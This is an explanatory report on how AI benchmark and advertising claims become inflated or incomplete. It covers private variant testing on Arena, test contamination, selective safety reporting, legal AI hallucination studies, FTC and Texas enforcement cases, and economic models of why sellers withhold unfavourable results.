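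The test set-up alone can change a ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. In another review, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. OpenAI's model therefore looks far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 or somewhat behind it, depending on which of its two scores is used.

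### How much picking the best adds

Equally good variants of a model get different scores because every test has some random error. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of the 27 errors is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above zero, so the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This inflation is about 6 points for two variants, 15 for ten and 22 for 50, so it grows more slowly as variants are added.

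If some variants really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Call the standard deviation of the variants' true scores τ and that of the measurement error σ. The best of 27 measured scores will then be about 2.0 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average variant, and the share of that lead due to error is σ² / (τ² + σ²). With σ at 10 points, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (τ) | Best measured score, above the average variant | Real advantage of that variant | Inflation |
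|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When variants differ a lot, picking the best one is mostly sensible product development. Its score is still somewhat inflated, but a fresh test would on average remove the inflation and leave the real advantage.

### Private testing on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of the decided votes between them, but leaderboard scores can be so close that 20 points may move a model up several places.

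Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Arena, saw the scores privately and published only the one they preferred. The researchers scraped about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought the company's total to 43. In their published reply, Arena's operators dispute many of the paper's claims but not this count.

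The researchers then tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The paper's simulations are less convincing because their figures conflict. The gain from testing ten variants is about 100 points in a summary box, but the gain from testing 20 is about 50 points in the main text. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version, since the operators criticised a plot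 showing that gain.

Neither the count nor the simulations show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of its private variants. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account calls for some caution because he was unhappy with Meta and leaving to found a start-up. Still, auditors rarely get such an admission from a senior employee about the company's own published results.

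### The operators' reply and Arena's current rules

LMArena's operators put the gain much lower. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation did not separate random error from real differences between variants. The operators see no problem with real differences, because they consider helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose.

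They are right to separate the two, but random error matters more than they suggest. Their estimate implies an error of about 5 points for each variant, half the figure in the worked example, so testing 27 equally good variants would inflate the top score by about 10 points. In the experiment with identical copies, however, the margins of error were around 21 points each way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11. LMArena replied that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several copies and keeping the highest score.

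The defence that the differences are real also depends on what the developer does after the test. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer usually finishes with several candidates that are good at different tasks. If it picks the one that Arena's visitors like best, the score may accurately measure their preferences but be weak evidence of the model's accuracy on, for example, tax questions. If it releases a different variant from the one it tested, customers can't get the model that earned the score.

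The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. The paper describes it as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, and found no private variants from academic laboratories. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows, and helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Both accounts could be accurate if all developers were allowed to test privately but few knew they could. Both sides have commercial interests. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to companies that make models.

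The rules have since improved in some respects. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, includes these:

- Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, and Arena gives them the results privately.
- Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.
- A developer that wants a score listed shortly before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.
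- A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes.
- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap how many variants each developer could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. Arena did neither. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only the variant that a company releases appears on the public leaderboard.

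The "preliminary" label helps, but the rules don't specify how many new votes are enough. They also let Arena finalize a score after as few as 1,000 votes, although it typically collects more. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes LMArena's 11-point estimate would become about 19. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones instead of starting again, the inflation fades gradually. A score based on 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would keep three-fifths of the inflation.

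### Test questions in the training data

Running a benchmark again doesn't help if the model was trained on its questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public, sometimes with their answers. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. For example, suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having been trained on them. If a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it will score 67%, and repeating the test will give about the same score.

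A developer can look for this overlap by searching its training data for passages from the test, though a simple search will miss reworded or translated questions. Outsiders usually can't search because companies keep the data private. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. That includes IBM, the index's highest scorer. Readers therefore can't rule out inflated scores for any of these companies, though the finding doesn't show that the scores are inflated.

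Training on very similar questions can raise a score too. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has just 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. Still, the experiment suggests why access to users' questions is valuable. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, and a developer that tests more variants collects more of it.

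One way to prevent benchmark gaming is to keep the questions secret. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in the September update of its Intelligence Index for this reason. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

### Capability benchmarks and responsible-AI benchmarks

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report in the first place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked seven well-known models against nine capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. It then checked them against nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, covering subjects such as bias, factual accuracy, resistance to misuse and manipulation. These are the numbers of benchmarks for which it found a result from the developer:

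| Model | Capability, out of 9 | Responsible AI, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers filled 57% of the capability cells and 8% of the other cells. This gap mostly concerns results that readers can compare between companies. A developer that wrote its own bias test and published every detail would still have a blank cell for BBQ, the bias benchmark on the list. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run their own safety tests and try to break their own models, but says they rarely report results on a shared set of benchmarks.

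Some scores may be missing for innocent reasons. A developer may consider BBQ, which dates from 2021, too old to be useful or unsuited to its product. But the choice of test can't explain the whole gap, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index accepted any suitable risk evaluation, not just named benchmarks, and still found three times as many companies publishing capability results as risk results.

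The lack of a shared safety benchmark makes it easier for developers to leave out safety scores. Customers will notice if a company omits a programming test that its rivals all report, but hardly anyone will notice a missing bias score when most companies don't publish one.

### How often models guess

A single test can produce both a flattering score and an unflattering one. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and mathematics, and models may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly rather than declines.

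According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra also guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's late-October article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 59% and 4% is large.

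The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. If a model knows 70 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers. A model that knows 40 and guesses on 30% of the rest also gives 18. A buyer needs both accuracy and the hallucination rate, and a seller can make either model look better by publishing only the more favorable figure.

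OpenAI gave factual accuracy more prominence in September 2026 than in November. Its September launch post, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, has a section headed "Factuality" and describes GPT-6 Astra's factual accuracy as state of the art. The French technology news site LeMagIT (2026) reported that independent evaluators had found significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-6 Astra, but no major advance overall. The headings of OpenAI's November post for GPT-6.2 cover professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but not factuality. None of the seven highlights at the start of the GPT-6.2 system card is about factual errors either.

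The evidence that OpenAI promotes a subject only when it has good news is modest, although that would explain this pattern. A post can discuss factual errors under another heading, and OpenAI does report on them elsewhere, as in the "Hallucinations" section of its October system card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The November rates also look much better than the 89% that Stanford HAI lists for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, so OpenAI could have presented the 59% as progress, although the test may have changed in between.

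The coding results a developer chooses can also differ from those an outsider finds. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI promised cleaner code in its GPT-6.2 launch post and cited FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark on which Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, the new Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol scored 3 points lower than the model it replaced, mainly because it dropped 14 points on a test in which it more often left key facts out of its answers. Artificial Analysis published these results on launch day, so OpenAI may not have had them when it wrote the post. Artificial Analysis also confirmed one of OpenAI's main claims by ranking Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. The results OpenAI chose could all be accurate and still give a better impression of the model than a wider set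 would.

### Would better records reveal a missing score?

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, would help readers interpret the scores that developers do publish. The system gathers results from existing databases and links each one to its benchmark, the part of the benchmark used, the scoring rule, the test settings and who reported it. It flags missing settings, sparse documentation, results from a single source and conflicting scores.

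A complete card would expose many of the problems with settings, such as when one company reports a score from a specially adapted set-up and another reports a score from the standard one. Few cards are complete so far, because developers and outside testers rarely publish all their settings. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields are filled in.

A missing result is much harder to catch. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants privately and publishes only one score, 1,320. The Evaluation Card could include that score, its settings and its source, along with a warning that nobody else has reported one. It would have no entry for the other 26 because the system draws on published material. Reuel and colleagues chose this limit deliberately, arguing that evaluators would be discouraged from using the cards if they were asked to fill in information that was never published.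 They leave commitments made before a test to preregistration.

The cards could still give indirect clues. If an outsider later tests the released model and gets a different score, the system can flag the disagreement if it exceeds the 5% threshold. A score of 1,295 wouldn't be flagged, because the 25-point difference is less than 2% of the score, although it could be worth several places on a leaderboard. A reader could also notice that a developer reported a benchmark for its last three models but not for the new one. That would be a good reason to ask the company why, but it wouldn't prove that the new model had a bad result.

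Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score, which would solve the problem on Arena directly. They accept that developers have valid reasons to test privately, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous. A developer might also test less if it had to publish every failure. A milder limit of three variants would cut the inflation in the worked example from about 20 points to about 8. Arena could also publish the number of variants each developer tested, so that readers could estimate the inflation. Or it could calculate the final score only from votes cast after release, which would remove the inflation caused by random error without revealing anything about the rejected variants.

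All these rules depend on Arena running the test and knowing how many variants a developer submitted. Developers run most other benchmarks on their own computers, where no outsider can count the attempts.

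## Advertised accuracy compared with independent tests

An advertised claim can be easier to check than a benchmark score, because outsiders can sometimes test the product themselves. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three AI tools that answer lawyers' questions and cite cases and statutes. The sellers had advertised that such tools largely or entirely avoided hallucinations, but the three gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions.

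### What the legal research companies promised

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive said that this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI.

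LexisNexis promises less than it seems to, because a citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real opinion by another judge. The link worked, so the advertisement was arguably accurate, but a lawyer who trusted the answer would have been misled.

### How the researchers tested the tools

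Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on the date or the court. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake the tool should have corrected. They preregistered the questions in March 2024, before running all but one of them, so they couldn't pick the ones the products got wrong.

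The researchers graded an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth person regraded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades, and agreed with 85.4% of them. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
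|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the hallucination column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's hallucination rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and a single false statement made a whole answer count as hallucinated. Some of Westlaw's mistakes were serious. In one answer, it said that a Nebraska court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible.

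The companies were right that their method helped. Without a legal database, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Part of the difference between GPT-4 and the companies' tools may be because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

### The dispute over which product to test

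The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guides and articles. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers hadn't tested.

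Both objections were fair, although Thomson Reuters had caused much of the problem by refusing the researchers access. It then let them test the Westlaw product, which hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters still disputed the result. In a reply that Practice Source reposted, the company said its Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". That figure and the study's 42% could both be correct. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to find out whether the sellers had solved the problem, and did not present their results as the error rate in everyday use. Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, so its questions may have been more typical. But outsiders would need to see those questions and the grading rules before giving the 90% much weight.

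LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. In the study, that was true of the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI, but the rate for Lexis+ AI was only about one and a half times that of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool.

### Newer tests without the market leaders

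These error rates are for products from spring 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current versions. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests. The company said its "promise is not perfection" but still promised hallucination-free linked citations.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared ChatGPT, three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of human lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy made up half of the score. All four products beat the lawyers, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the products' scores were within four points of each other on average. ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialist tools, which suggests that their large advantage over general models in 2024 may have shrunk. The two studies used different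 questions and grading rules, so their results can't be used to measure any change.

Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI appears in the Vals results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major company took part and then didn't want its results published. As with private testing on Arena, buyers see scores only from companies that were willing to publish them. A company may have a good reason to withdraw, such as the test having used an outdated version of its product, but the published results don't help a customer choose between the two largest providers.

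### What Workado's 98% measured

Regulators have also compared advertised figures with test results. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final in August.

Workado had not built the model behind its detector. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, two students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had put it on Hugging Face. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. It never tested the detector on the marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted, and took its accuracy figure from the students' published results:

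| Result | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy on academic text |
| 74.5% | Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected |

The popular comparison of 98% with 53% exaggerates the gap because the two figures measure different things. Suppose the last two results came from one test with 500 human texts and 500 AI texts. The model would have caught 266 of the AI texts and correctly cleared 479 of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 74.5%, which is far below 98% but much better than guessing. The FTC nevertheless called 53% the "accuracy rate" in its press release, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

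The release also attributed the result to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model, so the unfavourable figures came from its developers. Their Hugging Face documentation was less helpful than their full results. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje's card for a related model, lists 98.2% accuracy for the academic detector under a heading that limits the figure to text like its training data. A reseller could easily copy the figure without the heading. The card links to further metrics but doesn't give that detector's results on other kinds of text.

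### What Workado had to tell its customers

The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado also had to email its subscribers that the FTC had accused it of making the 98% claim without proof. The required email does not include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures, so subscribers would not learn from it how often the detector was wrong.

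The FTC's order requires Workado to keep any test or complaint that contradicts one of its claims until five years after it last makes that claim. Such a legal duty to preserve unfavourable results is rare. The FTC can demand the records, but the order does not require Workado to publish them.

The FTC seems to have considered a stronger requirement. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement to post a summary of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order nor the final one contains that requirement, though both still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its detectors' effectiveness on its website and submit them to outside testing. The FTC declined,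 replying that its ban on unsupported claims was enough.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes, is a less clear example of false advertising. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state's attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it strongly believed in the figure.

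Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations before the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per output, that would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on which mistakes counted as severe and whether an "output" was a whole summary or one sentence. For the same software, the rate per sentence would be much lower than the rate per summary.

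The settlement addressed this ambiguity by requiring Pieces to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces also had to warn customers about known uses or misuses that could increase the risk of harm. Texas thus required some disclosure of limitations, which the FTC did not require from Workado. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces said the state could end it after one.

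### Why false claims are easier to punish than omissions

The FTC's case against Workado relied on substantiation, the rule that an advertiser must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate without evidence for marketing copy, so the FTC didn't have to prove how accurate the detector was on that text.

The rule also discourages a company from relying on its best test and ignoring the others. Workado's evidence must be sufficient in light of "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so the company can't cite the 98.3% result and disregard the 74.5% one. How much testing an AI company needs is less certain. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the standard is still developing and expects it to require information about both training and testing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

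Requiring companies to substantiate their claims is much less useful when a company leaves out a weakness, because there may be no claim to substantiate. Workado could comply with its order by never mentioning accuracy again. Its customers would then not be misled by a false accuracy figure, but they would know less than if Workado had published all three results.

An omission can still be deceptive under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, but only if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and the missing information is important enough to affect their decisions. Deceptive omissions are usually half-truths. If the developer of the invented translation model advertised "reliable translation in 12 languages" without mentioning its very low score for Tigrinya, customers would reasonably assume that Tigrinya worked too. An advertisement that gave only the price and speed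 would be harder to challenge, unless the model was so poor that selling it as a translator was itself misleading.

Complete silence about a limitation may instead count as an unfair practice. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC ruled that a tractor manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to adequately warn farmers that hot fuel could spray out. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A translation tool that drops "not" from dosage instructions might meet that test, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse answers in one dialect probably wouldn't. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, asked the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, but the agency declined.

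### How FTC policy has changed

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive or harm consumers. One was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate product reviews. The FTC argued that customers could use it to post fake reviews, and the resulting order banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service.

The agency cancelled that order in December 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to review past orders and change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first result of that review. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published the reviews, and the tool had legitimate uses,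 such as drafting an honest review.

Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift from punishing tools that someone might misuse to punishing the misuse itself. The decision is weak evidence that the agency has become more tolerant of false accuracy claims, because Rytr was not accused of making any. The cancellation order says that companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities should still be held accountable. The same leadership had approved the Workado order 3–0 four months earlier.

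The change may matter more when a company omits a limitation. The FTC criticised the Rytr complaint for alleging unfairness without adequately showing that injury was likely or weighing the tool's benefits. If it applies the same standard to a company that doesn't disclose a weakness, it will need good evidence of harm, which is hard to collect when the company holds most of the test results.

### Why these cases can't give an industry-wide rate

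Workado and Pieces attracted attention because their claims looked suspicious, and Magesh and colleagues chose products from two dominant companies that had made unusually strong promises. Readers can therefore infer little about AI advertising in general from how many of these claims failed. Enforcement cases are also more likely to involve precise numbers, because a regulator can compare "98%" with a test result much more easily than "trusted by professionals".

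A useful estimate would start with a random sample of AI advertisements, including those with no figures. Researchers would record each claim, ask the company for its evidence and test the product on the tasks it was sold for. They would also need to report how many companies refused access, because leaving those companies out could make the industry look more accurate than it is.

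## Why sellers withhold unfavourable results

The market for AI rarely meets the conditions that would lead companies to publish bad test results. Economists showed in the early 1980s that, under those conditions, almost every seller would publish, including sellers of poor products. Buyers would assume the worst about any result they couldn't find, so a company would gain nothing by hiding a bad one.

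### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing or state only a minimum, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors.

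The same reasoning applies to product quality. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every seller is silent, buyers pay the average, $50. Sellers with products above 50 will then publish their results to get a higher price. The remaining silent products have an average quality of 25, so sellers above 25 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until almost no seller is silent.

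Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about a salesman who may conceal any of his data but not misreport it. The buyer's best strategy is to assume that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. This works only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing. AI customers can rarely detect missing results because they don't know which tests a developer ran.

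Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that someone can easily verify. A doctor's record of malpractice suits qualifies, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" doesn't, because nobody has defined "best". Many general claims about a model's safety have the same problem.

### How costs and uncertainty protect silent sellers

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the cost of disclosure as one of two standard reasons why unravelling stops. Such costs include the expense of verifying a result and the value of the information to competitors.

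Suppose publishing costs $10, and call the quality of the seller who is indifferent between publishing and silence T. Everyone below T is silent, so silent products have an average quality of T/2 and sell for that price. The indifferent seller would keep T − 10 after publishing:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

Sellers below 20 don't publish their results, and their products sell for $10. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of $50 nobody publishes.

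Unravelling also stops when buyers can't tell whether a seller has any result to publish. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) seeks to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Smith's account of the model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pass for uninformed ones.

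Take 1,000 sellers, of whom a random half have tested their products. The 500 untested products have an average quality of 50. Among the tested ones, 5T score below T, with an average of T/2. Buyers pay the average quality of all the silent products, and this must equal T, because the seller at the threshold is indifferent:

(500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T) = T

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41.4. If 900 sellers have tested, the equation becomes (100 × 50 + 9T × T/2) / (100 + 9T) = T, and the threshold falls to about 24.0.

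| Sellers who have tested | Threshold and price of silent products | Tested sellers who stay silent | Average quality of their products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 41.4 | 207 | 20.7 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 24.0 | 216 | 12.0 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | Almost none | Close to 0 |

Until nearly everyone tests, more testing doesn't reduce the number of sellers who hide a result. But their average gain falls from about $21 to $12 because buyers become more suspicious.

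A public list of which sellers have tested, even without their results, would have a larger effect. Buyers could then tell tested products from untested ones, so sellers who had tested could no longer withhold a bad result and pass as untested. Unravelling would resume among these sellers even if only half of all sellers had tested.

Such a list would also weaken the incentive to test. When half the sellers have tested and sellers can stay silent, one who tests receives $58.60 on average, compared with $41.40 for one who doesn't. With a public list, both would average $50, so even a small testing cost would make testing unprofitable. Sellers would need another reason to test, such as a legal duty or a customer's demand.

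Smith cites research finding that managers issue forecasts containing bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about the current price, but real managers may want a reputation for honesty or fear a lawsuit if they delay. The same motives may explain why Anthropic and Google have voluntarily disclosed some embarrassing failures.

### Whether people read silence as bad news

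The models also depend on buyers drawing the right conclusion from a missing result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and receivers had to act on what they learned. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. They withheld bad news partly because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was left out, at least without repeated feedback.

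AI customers get little feedback because they seldom find out what a missing score would have been. However, the experiment did not test professional buyers, who may be more suspicious than players in a laboratory.

In the worked example, naivety has a large effect even if only some buyers are naive. Suppose disclosure is free and buyers know every seller has tested, but half of them value a product with an undisclosed result at 50, while the other half correctly value it at T/2. If the price is the average of the two valuations, the threshold is T = 25 + T/4, or about 33, so a third of sellers can profit from silence. A column on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence implies.

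### Six reasons an AI developer might stay silent

**Testing costs** may lead a company to skip a test, so that it has no result to withhold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Either result can mislead on its own, because a model with safeguards may look safe until someone gets round them, while the same model without them may look more dangerous than the product is. A company that runs only one test could be choosing the more flattering one or saving the cost of the other. Test methods are also immature. In a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

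The evidence that **legal exposure** leads sellers to withhold results is mostly testimony, including Rodriguez and colleagues' report that fear of liability discourages openness inside companies. A published failure could help someone suing the developer, but the law can also encourage disclosure, since a company that warned its customers may be in a stronger position than one that didn't. Lawyers may also have removed a bad result for an innocent reason, because the test was too small to support any public statement. This explanation is more convincing if the company also left out good results from equally small tests.

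Developers have a strong reason to withhold test materials that contain **attack information**. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) accept in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that some materials are too dangerous to publish, but their survey of typical gaps shows that developers leave out much more. For example, when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason for its danger threshold. Unlike a list of working attack prompts, an explanation of the threshold usually wouldn't help an attacker.

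They propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Authors would publish their test materials by default. If that were too risky, they would show the materials to confidential reviewers and publish a summary. If confidential review were also impossible, they could mention the result but not use it as evidence that a model was safe enough to release. The last rule imposes some of the scepticism that Milgrom expected from buyers. It would not apply to system cards, which companies publish themselves.

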